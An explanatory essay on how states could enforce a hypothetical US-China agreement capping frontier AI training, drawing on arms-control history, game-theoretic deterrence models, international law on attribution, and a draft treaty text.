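# Enforcing International AI Agreements: What Happens After a Violation Is Found

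## Why is catching a violation only half of enforcing an AI agreement?

States that agree to limit a weapon or a technology have to decide how they will know if one of them cheats and what they will do about it. Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping the agreement. Enforcement is whatever the other parties do after they find a violation to make the violator stop, undo its gain or regret it. Both are meant to secure compliance. Most experience with enforcement comes from arms control and trade law. Almost none comes from artificial intelligence (AI), because as of December 2026 the United States and China have no binding limit on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). Any account of enforcing such a limit is therefore hypothetical.

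Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the classic argument that detection alone does not deter cheating. When he wrote *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the research institute RAND, debate focused on whether inspectors and instruments could detect a secret nuclear test. Iklé (1960) argued that a government tempted to cheat weighs its likely gain against what will happen once others find out, so even a high chance of exposure will not stop it if the consequences look bearable. He examined four possible consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures by that country to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoring it.

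Iklé developed the argument in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, which the arms control analyst Brad Roberts revisited in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001). According to Roberts, Iklé had little faith in world opinion because the public forgets quickly. He expected political and economic sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also doubted that injured governments would keep sanctions up, because they might not want to risk other long-term policies over a violation that had already succeeded.

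Iklé's discussion of military measures is the most useful part. Suppose one state tests in secret, and the other would resume its own tests if it found out. If the cheating stays hidden, the violator pulls ahead. If it is discovered, both sides are back where they would have been without a treaty. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". This may slightly overstate the case, since a state that valued the treaty does lose something when it collapses. But a state that signed intending to cheat loses very little, and only measures that leave it worse off than before will deter it. Those measures require a "double sacrifice" from the state that takes them, which Iklé described as heavier defence spending and the risk of a sharper military competition.

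Roberts concluded that the underlying problem Iklé described had hardly changed between 1961 and 2001. The United States joined more than 30 arms control measures in that period, many with their own bodies for handling disputes, and Roberts credited them with a good deal of compliance by many states. But Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a determined cheat back into compliance, apart from those where the state's regime had changed. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, later applied Iklé's question to four historical cases, from the Versailles treaty to North Korea.

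### From a suspicious signal to changed behaviour

Several steps separate the first sign of cheating from a change in the violator's behavior, and an agreement can fail at any of them.

Catching a violation begins with a signal, such as an unexplained power load, a shipment of chips that never reached its declared address, or a tip from an employee. Most signals have a possible innocent explanation. A cluster with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts around the clock (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*), but so do some cryptocurrency mines and factories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a series of escalating steps for ambiguous findings. The verifying side could ask for clarification, investigate a particular site, demand more intrusive checks, demand a temporary pause of the suspect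 computers, and finally impose partial penalties. Each step takes time, and the suspect state controls much of the pace.

The next step is attribution, which means establishing who committed the violation and whether a government is responsible for it. A cloud company may have rented its chips to a customer without knowing what they would be used for, or a firm may have broken the rules without its government's knowledge or with its tacit approval. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring host governments to report misuse on their territory. A host government should notice such misuse sooner than a foreign inspector would, so its silence would count as a sign of complicity. The rule is sensible, but it would treat an incompetent regulator much like a complicit one.

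Somebody must also decide that a breach has occurred, and other governments must believe it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, in what became known as the Yellow Rain affair. It failed to convince its own allies, and Roberts reports that many of them came to distrust American evidence in general. Some of that distrust may have been convenient, since disputing evidence is easier than joining in a punishment. Accusations under an AI agreement could easily meet the same disbelief, because part of the evidence would come from intelligence agencies, and outsiders can't easily check it.

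After states decide that a violation has occurred, they still have to respond, and responding requires them to give something up. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council agreed unanimously that Iraq must give up its unconventional weapons, and for some years it backed the inspectors. Then some permanent members grew eager to trade for Iraqi oil, and the consensus broke down. States are also less willing to act when the violator is far away. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in restoring North Korean compliance, and East Asian governments took equally little interest in restoring Iraq's.

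Finally, the response has to change what the violator does. Iklé warned that a violator might "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", and a state that has prepared for sanctions may do so.

Better detection alone has a limited effect on enforcement if the later steps often fail. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five steps (signal, attribution, decision, response, changed behaviour) has an 80% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have succeeded. Enforcement then succeeds with probability 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. Perfect detection makes the first step certain, but raises this only to 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%. Better verification might help more than this in practice, because clear evidence also makes attribution and decision easier, but it does much less for response and changed behaviour.

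Within a country, courts and police supply those last links, but no equivalent body has authority over states. In the nuclear field, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and refers apparent violations to governments, chiefly through the Security Council. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) describes this system as collective, with states coordinating their responses to a violation rather than acting alone. That is a fair account of the design, but the disputes over Iraq show how much it depends on agreement among the Council's permanent members. The United States and China are both permanent members, so each could veto any Council sanctions against it. The response would then be left to the injured state, meaning the one to which the violator owed the broken obligation, and any partners it could persuade.

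One reason Roberts saw for optimism in 2001 was that the worst violators of the day were isolated, fairly weak states rather than equals of the United States. A US-China agreement would lack that advantage. It would be more like the situation Iklé wrote about, in which two nuclear-armed rivals had little prospect of forcing each other to do anything.

### What an AI agreement would limit

Some AI agreements need little enforcement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible agreements into five families: sharing knowledge, sharing resources such as chips, pooling resources for a common goal, preparing for emergencies, and regulating how states develop and use AI. Parties have the most to gain by cheating on agreements in the last family, which includes most proposals for preventing catastrophic risks.

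The most familiar target is the scale of training, measured in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a developer runs over data to build a model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat the size of a training run as a rough proxy for danger, partly because inspectors can work with it. Proposed caps differ by as much as a factor of a thousand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who propose a coalition led by the United States and China, would forbid runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Al Ramiah and colleagues set the cap at 10<sup>25</sup>, and two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set it at 10<sup>27</sup>.

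An agreement could also limit chips, by restricting how many a state makes, who may hold them and where. Or it could limit research. The coalition proposal would restrict dangerous AI research along with training, and interest in this kind of limit has grown as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which staff at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The staff acknowledged that such tools do not yet exist.

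Most proposals rely on counting chips, whatever they aim to limit, because chips are the part of AI that an inspector can find. Data and algorithms take up almost no space and are easy to copy. Electricity is measurable, but everyone uses it. Advanced AI chips are specialised physical objects with a narrow supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces nearly all the most advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. If inspectors can account for nearly every chip and show that each is being used for something permitted, they can rule out a large secret training run without reading anyone's code.

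The method has gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten use one count that puts production at about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They estimate that even after further tracing, something like a million chips would be unaccounted for. Algorithms also improve, so a given number of chips can do more each year, and a cap that was strict when signed may be loose a few years later.

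### What the verification research leaves out

Researchers have put much more work into checking compliance with limits like these than into what to do after finding a violation. Scher and Thiergart state that "enforcement is out of scope for this report". Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone must still penalise or stop the violator after detection, but say they do not cover this step. They briefly list some options, including suspending one's own compliance, sanctions, export controls (rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods, software or services abroad), and cyber or physical attack. They add that, ideally, such measures would deter violations so well that nobody would ever have to use them. This is the problem Iklé raised, since the measures deter only if the violator expects them to be used and to hurt.

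Other work also leaves open what should happen after a violation is found. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) leaves enforcement strategies, including how to make a response proportionate, to future research. Koopmanschap and Barten use "enforcement" in their subtitle mainly to mean technical controls that prevent violations, and they list the lack of a response to detected violations among their paper's limitations. *AI Verification* (Harack, April 2026) argues for verification and explains how two governments could check each other's computations without exposing secrets, but it doesn't go beyond the result of the check. The abstract of *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) likewise describes precedents, checkable claims and three approaches to verifying them.

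There is a decent argument for separating verification from enforcement. Harack and colleagues point out that if states cannot detect cheating at all, an agreement is unlikely to affect what they do, so there is a case for putting verification first. Baker and colleagues note that the nuclear field divides the work the same way, with the IAEA verifying and states enforcing. But the two tasks overlap. A chip that refuses to run an unapproved job does both, and a government can use a list of known data centres to see where it might act. Harack and colleagues treat whether to write parts of enforcement into the agreement as an open political choice, and doing so would change what the verifiers have to do.

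### The hidden-cluster case

An invented example makes the problem concrete. Suppose an agreement caps any training run at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. One party, which could be either the United States or China, secretly assembles 100,000 H100-equivalents and begins a run with a goal of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, ten times the cap. Assume that each H100-equivalent performs about 4×10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second and that the cluster never stops. Then:

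100,000 × 4×10<sup>14</sup> = 4×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second

4×10<sup>19</sup> × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per day

| Day | Training completed (FLOP) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The secret run begins |
| 29 | 10<sup>26</sup> | The run passes the cap |
| 90 | 3.1×10<sup>26</sup> | The other party finds the cluster |
| About 290 | 10<sup>27</sup> | The run reaches its goal |

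A cluster of this size is near the upper end of what a state might hide. It would draw about 100 megawatts at the ratio given earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a site would be difficult to conceal, but they do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The run stays within the cap for the first four weeks, although hiding the cluster may well have broken a duty to declare it. By day 90 the run has used three times the permitted computation and is less than a third complete. The violator already has a partly trained model, which it can copy elsewhere. The injured state therefore has to stop the rest of the run and deal with the existing model. It has about 200 days to attribute the violation, decide on a response, carry it out and see it take effect.

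Those 200 days can shrink or grow. If the violator doubles its chips on the day of discovery, 100 days remain. If its engineers get the same capability from half the computation, the run reaches its real goal around day 145, which is 55 days after discovery. A response that took half the chips out of use would extend the remaining time to about 400 days.

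## When does the threat of a response deter cheating?

A government considering a secret training run like the one in the hidden-cluster case has to guess whether the other side will find out and how it would respond. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show how much each guess matters. The two models below use invented payoffs to show which changes would make cheating no longer worth the risk. The payoffs are not estimates of what the United States or China would gain by cheating.

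### A single decision to cheat

Suppose a state decides only once whether to comply or cheat, and set the value of complying at 0. The value of cheating then depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that the other side detects the violation
- q, the chance that it carries out its response after detecting one
- L, the cost of that response to the violator
- G, the violator's gain if nobody finds out
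- g, the gain the violator keeps even if somebody does

With probability 1 − p the violation stays hidden and brings in G. With probability p it comes to light, and the violator keeps g but can expect to lose qL. Cheating is therefore worth:

(1 − p)G + p(g − qL)

If detection is certain, p equals 1 and only g − qL remains, so cheating is still worthwhile whenever g exceeds qL. This is Iklé's argument. In the "heads you lose, tails we're even" bet, g − qL equals zero.

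Take G = 100, g = 60 and L = 80:

| Chance of detection (p) | Chance of a response (q) | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −12 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

Starting from even odds on both, perfect detection lowers the value of cheating more than a guaranteed response does (to 20 rather than 40), so inspectors are well worth having. But neither improvement is enough alone. Even with perfect detection, the chance of a response has to exceed 75% before cheating stops being worthwhile. The margin in the last row is also very thin, since cheating would be worthwhile again if the violator kept 61 instead of 60.

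The injured state can also try to shrink g. If the violator could keep only 20, then with 90% detection a response that came half the time would deter it, because cheating would be worth −8. In the hidden-cluster case, g is the partly trained model and whatever the engineers learned from training it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns chips with built-in compliance controls, approaches stability in this way, by looking for the kind of agreement that would give the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning an AI race.

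### Repeated dealings and slow responses

States usually deal with each other many times, so a violator may lose future cooperation as well as pay a penalty. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two states does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both comply. A state's payoff is T when it cheats and the other complies, R when both comply, and P when both cheat, with T > R > P. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures patience. If δ is 0.9, a payoff in the next round counts for 90% of the same payoff now.

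Suppose the injured state needs k rounds to detect a violation and respond, and that both sides then cheat forever. Game theorists call this harsh rule the grim trigger. A state that always complies gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheater gets T for k rounds and P from then on, which is worth:

[T(1 − δ<sup>k</sup>) + Pδ<sup>k</sup>]/(1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T − δ<sup>k</sup>(T − P), or after rearranging:

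δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, δ<sup>k</sup> is about 0.53 after six rounds and 0.48 after seven, so cooperation is sustainable only if the lag is at most six rounds. The total payoff is 30 for complying, compared with 28.7 for cheating with a six-round lag and 30.9 with a seven-round lag. The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on patience, and is 13 rounds if δ is 0.95 but only three if it is 0.8.

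James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived the same condition for continuous time. He defined the lag as the time during which the other state cannot detect the cheating or cannot respond to it. Time spent on attribution, persuading allies and getting approval at home therefore counts just as much as time before detection. Detecting a secret cluster on its first day would do little to deter cheating if the response took two years.

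*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) describes earlier work on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players could switch strategies at any moment. Faster reactions led to quicker retaliation and more cooperation. The paper also cites a proof by Fudenberg and colleagues that cooperation is possible even when players observe each other late, provided they wait long enough before responding. But waiting is a poor option if the violator gains an advantage in the meantime.

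### When the violator keeps a lasting lead

The condition above assumes that discovery leaves the violator worse off than compliance would have. A technological lead might change that. Keep T = 5, R = 3 and δ = 0.9, but let the violator's payoff in each round after discovery be something other than 1:

| Violator's payoff after discovery | Longest lag at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 rounds |
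| 2 | 3 rounds |
| 2.5 | 2 rounds |
| 3 or more | None |

If the violator's payoff after discovery is at least R, the threat of a response doesn't deter cheating, however patient the state is. The violator gets more than R during the lag and at least R in every later round, so cheating is better for any δ below 1. If the later payoff is above R, a patient state has more reason to cheat than an impatient one.

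Fearon pointed out that conditional retaliation can fail when an action changes the sides' future bargaining power, because the injured side may no longer be able to retaliate effectively. His example was civil war, where a faction that wins control of the state can break a power-sharing deal once and permanently weaken its opponents.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers an extreme AI case. In its model, whoever first attains artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) dominates everyone else. A nuclear power that strikes first has to fear a retaliatory strike, but the losers in this model have no comparable threat to make. Total dominance is a strong assumption, since rivals can copy ideas and catch up. But even a much smaller lead can be enough to make the threat of ending cooperation ineffective, if it leaves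 the violator as well off after discovery as it would have been under the agreement. The response then has to take the gain away or penalize the violator in other areas.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It treats the race to artificial superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather both hold back than get ahead while the other holds back. T is then below R, and the condition holds however long the lag. The paper argues that if political leaders understood the danger, the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce restraint. That could be right for superintelligence, but it requires both governments to believe that winning is nearly as dangerous as losing, and each to trust that the other believes it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states choosing whether to race or pause, but it allows for a "safe win" in which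 one state gains supremacy without losing control. A government that thinks a safe win is likely has an ordinary temptation to cheat, as does one that breaks a modest training cap without expecting a catastrophe.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a US-China pause in which the time to respond to cheating gradually runs out. In its example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret effort would need only 5.74 months by month 24. Deterrence requires more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks, but neither state will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating. On these assumptions, cooperation can last through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

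A follower catches up sooner when the two countries are more alike. One that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. All these figures come from an illustrative scenario, with payoffs that Gan assumed rather than estimated.

### Why threats lose credibility

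So far q has been taken as given, and the grim trigger has been automatic. In practice, a government decides whether to respond after a violation, when deterrence has already failed and responding may bring it little benefit and harm its own interests. A threat is credible if the government that made it would still find it worth carrying out at that point.

No third party can enforce a treaty between states, so the economist Scott Barrett argued in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, which means that its members must find it in their own interest both to comply and to punish those who don't. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* explains that this is hard because punishment usually hurts the states that impose it. Larger violations bring larger rewards, so deterring them takes stiffer penalties,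 which hurt those states more and are therefore less credible. Barrett concluded that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good.

A harsher penalty can therefore deter less if the violator thinks it is less likely to be imposed. Suppose detection is perfect and the gain from cheating, g, is 60. A penalty of 80 that the violator thinks is 90% likely deters cheating, because the expected penalty is 72. A penalty of 200 that the violator thinks is only 25% likely does not, because the expected penalty is 50.

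A threat is more credible when states want to carry it out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bans trade in those chemicals between members and non-members. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that this threat was credible because the ban also protected the members. Without it, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone the members' cuts. Members never had to impose the ban.

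The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, had a much weaker enforcement mechanism. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but this penalty depended on the violator's cooperation. The country could demand a generous new limit before agreeing to join that period, or miss the target again and carry the penalty forward. Other members could also suspend its right to trade emission permits, but Barrett doubted that they would. Excluding a large seller would raise permit prices for buyers, and excluding a large buyer would lower them for sellers, so some compliant members would lose either way.

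Free-riding further weakens the threat when a response needs several countries. Suppose ten allies would each gain 20 if joint sanctions restored compliance, each would lose 5 by joining, and each contributes a tenth of the effect. Joining adds only 2 to an ally's own benefit, less than the 5 it loses, so it stays out. If all ten reason this way, there are no sanctions, although each would have been 15 better off with them. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that 200 countries can sustain full cooperation on some problems, while even three are too many on others.

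Penalties can hold a large group together if its members are willing to apply them. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) found that without penalties on non-participants, the only stable climate coalitions did very little, but that small trade penalties could sustain a large coalition.

A US-China agreement would have only two main parties, which should make it easier to enforce. Barrett thought bilateral agreements were easier to enforce than ones that supply a global public good. But the United States could not cut off advanced chip production by itself. It would need cooperation from the Netherlands and Taiwan, among others, and their companies would bear part of the cost.

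Even when only two states are involved, both have a reason to abandon a punishment once it has begun. Under the grim trigger, each gets 1 in every round after a violation, but would get 3 if they resumed cooperating. A violator that expects cooperation to resume will take the threat less seriously, and may be right to.

A shorter punishment would be more believable, but deterring cheating may take a long one if the response is slow. Suppose both sides return to compliance after a fixed number of punishment rounds. With the payoffs above and δ = 0.9, two rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating if the lag is one round. A lag of three rounds requires five rounds of punishment, and a lag of six requires 21. The injured state gives up 2 in each of those rounds and has to resist every offer to stop early, so a longer lag also makes the threat harder to believe.

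The "folk theorems" of game theory show that patient players who expect to keep meeting can sustain almost any cooperative outcome. Barrett cautioned against taking too much comfort from them, because the usual result assumes that the parties cannot renegotiate. If they can, the result no longer holds in general for three or more players.

Two players can avoid the problem if the punishment compensates the injured side. Suppose a state gets 0 when it complies while the other cheats, and the lag is one round. The violator cheats once and gets 5. In the next round it must comply while the injured state gets 5, and then both return to normal. Cheating is then worth 29.3 in total, less than the 30 from complying. The injured state has no reason to waive the punishment because it gains from it. The violator accepts because refusing would only postpone its return to cooperation.

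Under an AI agreement, the violator might have to switch off some of its chips for a time while the injured state kept using its own or even trained above the cap. Training above the cap would partly defeat the agreement's purpose of limiting dangerous systems. A violator with a lasting lead would also have little reason to accept either arrangement.

### Bargaining over terms that states can enforce

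Fearon's main argument was that enforcement cannot be separated from the bargaining that comes before it, because states choose among many possible agreements and the terms affect who will be tempted to cheat. In the repeated game, suppose an unequal deal gives one side 3.5 and the other 2.5 when both comply, instead of 3 each. The longest lag at which the agreement holds then falls from six rounds to four, because the disadvantaged state would cheat if the lag were any longer. Equal terms are easier to enforce between equally powerful states, but a weaker state may accept worse terms because it loses more if cooperation ends.

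States that care more about the future are easier to deter, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms because they expect to live with the result for a long time. In Fearon's model, the expected delay before agreement grows without limit as states discount the future less and less. Making an AI agreement look permanent might therefore make it harder to conclude, especially if it would freeze one side's lead in place.

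Fearon expected states to negotiate seriously mainly over agreements they thought they could enforce. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 fits this well, because each side could easily tell whether the other had resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere and could resume its own in reply. A good record of compliance with existing treaties may therefore partly reflect which treaties states were willing to sign, although scholars disagree about whether punishment does much to produce compliance.

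The absence of an agreement is also hard to interpret. Poor monitoring held back US-Soviet arms control in the 1950s, but Fearon thought bargaining was the bigger obstacle. The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, believed that the Soviet economy could not keep up the arms race indefinitely, and saw American military potential as bargaining power that the United States should not give up for little in return. Similarly, the lack of a binding US-China limit on frontier AI doesn't prove that either government thinks such a limit would be unenforceable, because one or both may expect better terms later.

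### Misperception, domestic politics and false alarms

The models assume that everyone knows p and q, but a violator acts on what it believes they are. If detection is certain and the injured state would respond 90% of the time, cheating is worth −12. But a violator that puts the chance of a response at only 50% will value cheating at 20, so even a sincere threat fails. If the violator instead overestimates the chance of a response, a bluff can work. Fearon's model of bargaining includes a similar uncertainty, since each state knows what it would lose without an agreement but not what the other would lose. A government can claim to be tougher than it is, so its statements alone are weak evidence of how it would respond.

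The models also represent each state as a single person with steady preferences. Fearon noted that elections, unstable governments and domestic pressure can shorten a government's horizon. If these lower δ from 0.9 to 0.8, the longest tolerable lag falls from six rounds to three. Losses and gains may also fall on different people. A leader might take the credit for an AI breakthrough while exporters lose sales to sanctions, in which case L is smaller for the person deciding than for the country. Lobbies in the injured country may also oppose a response that would benefit the country as a whole.

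False alarms weaken deterrence most directly. The one-time model values compliance at 0, which assumes that nobody ever punishes an innocent state. When p and q are both 0.9, cheating is worth −0.8. But if inspectors have a 10% chance of wrongly accusing a state that complied, and the other side responds to false accusations as readily as to true ones, complying is worth −0.1 × 0.9 × 80 = −7.2, and cheating becomes the better choice. In the repeated game, a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round would set off the grim trigger after 20 rounds on average, even if nobody ever cheated.

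A heavier penalty can restore deterrence in the one-time case, but it has to exceed about 89, compared with about 79 if there were no false alarms. A state that intends to comply would also face the heavier penalty if inspectors wrongly found a violation, which gives it less reason to sign.

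## Who decides that an agreement was broken, and what may the injured state lawfully do?

A state that punishes an innocent partner may wreck a working agreement and may itself break international law. An injured state's permitted responses to a violation therefore depend on who decides that a violation occurred, and on what evidence.

### Ambiguous evidence and secret sources

Evidence of a secret training run would probably arrive in pieces, none of them conclusive. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 suspicious sites hides a computing cluster, and that thermal satellite images flag 90% of the hidden clusters but also 10% of the innocent sites. A flagged site then has only about a 16% chance of being a cluster. A second signal of the same quality, such as an odd pattern of chip purchases, raises this to 62%, and a third raises it to 94%. These increases depend on the signals being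 independent, so three reports that all come from one informant are worth little more than one report.

International law has no single rule about how sure an accuser must be. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, considered what proof Britain needed after its warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain could not easily collect direct proof on another state's territory, so the Court let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as that evidence left no room for reasonable doubt. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court also ruled that the British navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by later sweeping the channel for evidence. Similarly, a state that broke into a foreign data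 centre's network to prove that a cluster existed might win its case and still have acted unlawfully.

The best evidence of a violation may also be the hardest to share. If an intelligence agency learned of the cluster from an employee, publishing the details could expose that person. If it learned from access to a power company's computers, publication would lead the violator to cut off that access, making the next violation harder to find. Agencies also commonly share secrets on condition that the recipient not pass them on, so an ally may be unable to show its own parliament what convinced it. One way around this is to use the intelligence to choose where inspectors look, so that they find evidence that can be made public. The IAEA tried this in 1993, when it used intelligence from member states to demand a special inspection in North Korea, but North Korea refused.

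### When a company's act counts as its government's

If a private firm owns the hidden cluster, the usual guide to whether its government is responsible is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Commission's articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them.

Under these articles, a government is responsible for everything its own organs, from the army to a town council, do in their official capacity, even if the officials disobeyed instructions. It is also responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is not normally responsible for what companies do, even those it owns. The Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* explains that international law recognises a state-owned company as a separate entity, so the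 state is responsible for its conduct only in exceptional cases. A state-owned cloud provider that rented out chips for a training run would probably count as an ordinary business unless the government had directed the run or given the company public powers.

A government can still be responsible for failing to stop a private act. The Commission's commentary, *State responsibility*, gives the example of a crowd that seizes an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible if it does not take all necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. The negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid much of the attribution problem in the same way, by making each government promise to prevent anyone on its territory from carrying out forbidden training. An absolute promise would be easiest to enforce, because the injured state would only have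 to show that the training took place there, but it would also penalise a government that a clever smuggler had fooled. A promise to take all reasonable measures would be fairer, but the two sides could argue for months about what was reasonable.

Even if officials had no part in starting the run, it becomes an act of the state if the government acknowledges it after the discovery and adopts it as its own.

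### Three ways to reach a ruling

The simplest arrangement is for each state to judge for itself. The main US-Soviet missile treaties worked largely this way, with each side collecting its own evidence and drawing its own conclusions. Nobody can block a state's judgment under this arrangement, but other states are free to reject it.

States can also set up a joint commission to discuss suspected violations. The United States and the Soviet Union created one in 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission. Soviet officials complained there that shelters used during construction work hid American missile silos from Soviet satellites, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. Baker and colleagues quote a 1985 study that calls such commissions perhaps the most important form of cooperation between parties. These commissions are good at clearing up misunderstandings, but they cannot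 rule against a member that denies a violation.

A third method is to let an international body vote. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members and can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority. This process can be slow. Iran's secret enrichment site became public in August 2002, and the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council the following February, three and a half years after the site became public. The hidden cluster could have completed its planned run four times in that period.

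The Chemical Weapons Convention has a 41-member Executive Council, which decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Any member of the Convention can request a challenge inspection at short notice. Unusually, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. On paper this is about as strong as such a rule can be, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how it would work against a major power.

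Neither body gives any single state a veto, but both depend on the Security Council, with its vetoes, for serious penalties. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. In 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua, and the United States then vetoed a Council resolution calling on it to comply.

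A veto can also stop an investigation. In 2017 a joint inquiry by the UN and the chemical weapons inspectorate blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. Within weeks Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the inquiry's mandate.

### Iraq in 2003

Iraq is the best-known case of states acting on a wrong finding. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously declared Iraq in material breach of its duty to disarm and gave it a final chance to comply. Inspectors returned and, in more than 700 inspections, found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

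In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented American intelligence to the Council, describing mobile laboratories for making biological weapons and aluminium tubes supposedly meant for uranium centrifuges. The claim about the laboratories depended heavily on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question. In March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme and said that documents about uranium purchases in Niger were not authentic. The United States and Britain could not win support for a second resolution and invaded anyway, arguing that earlier resolutions gave them enough authority. The American-led search that followed found no stockpiles, and in 2005 a US presidential commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their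 judgments about Iraq's weapons.

Iraq helped create the mistake by destroying much of its arsenal in 1991 without inspectors present and keeping poor records, so it could not prove the weapons were gone. The Council had good grounds for saying that Iraq had not accounted for its weapons. The mistake was to conclude that it still had them. An AI agreement could run into the same problem with chips, since a state that scrapped 50,000 of them without inspectors would look much like a state that had hidden them.

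The veto can protect accusers as well as violators. It ensured that the Security Council would never penalise the United States or Britain for acting on a false finding.

### A draft treaty with two judges

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and it shows how hard these problems are to solve on paper. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. They present the text as an illustration, call its numbers guesses and acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

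The draft has 15 articles. Besides the training caps described earlier, it requires governments to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into declared facilities within 120 days. They must also update their chip registers at least every 90 days. Chips count as working until officials certify their destruction, which addresses the Iraqi problem. Medium-sized training runs need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General. An Executive Council sits above it, with the United States and China as its first members.

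The violation in the hidden-cluster case would be fairly simple to prove. The cluster is more than 6,000 times larger than the draft lets a state keep undeclared, so inspectors would not need to establish what it was computing. If they could show that it had been training a model for about seven hours, that would also prove a breach of the draft's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the accuser would not have to prove intent.

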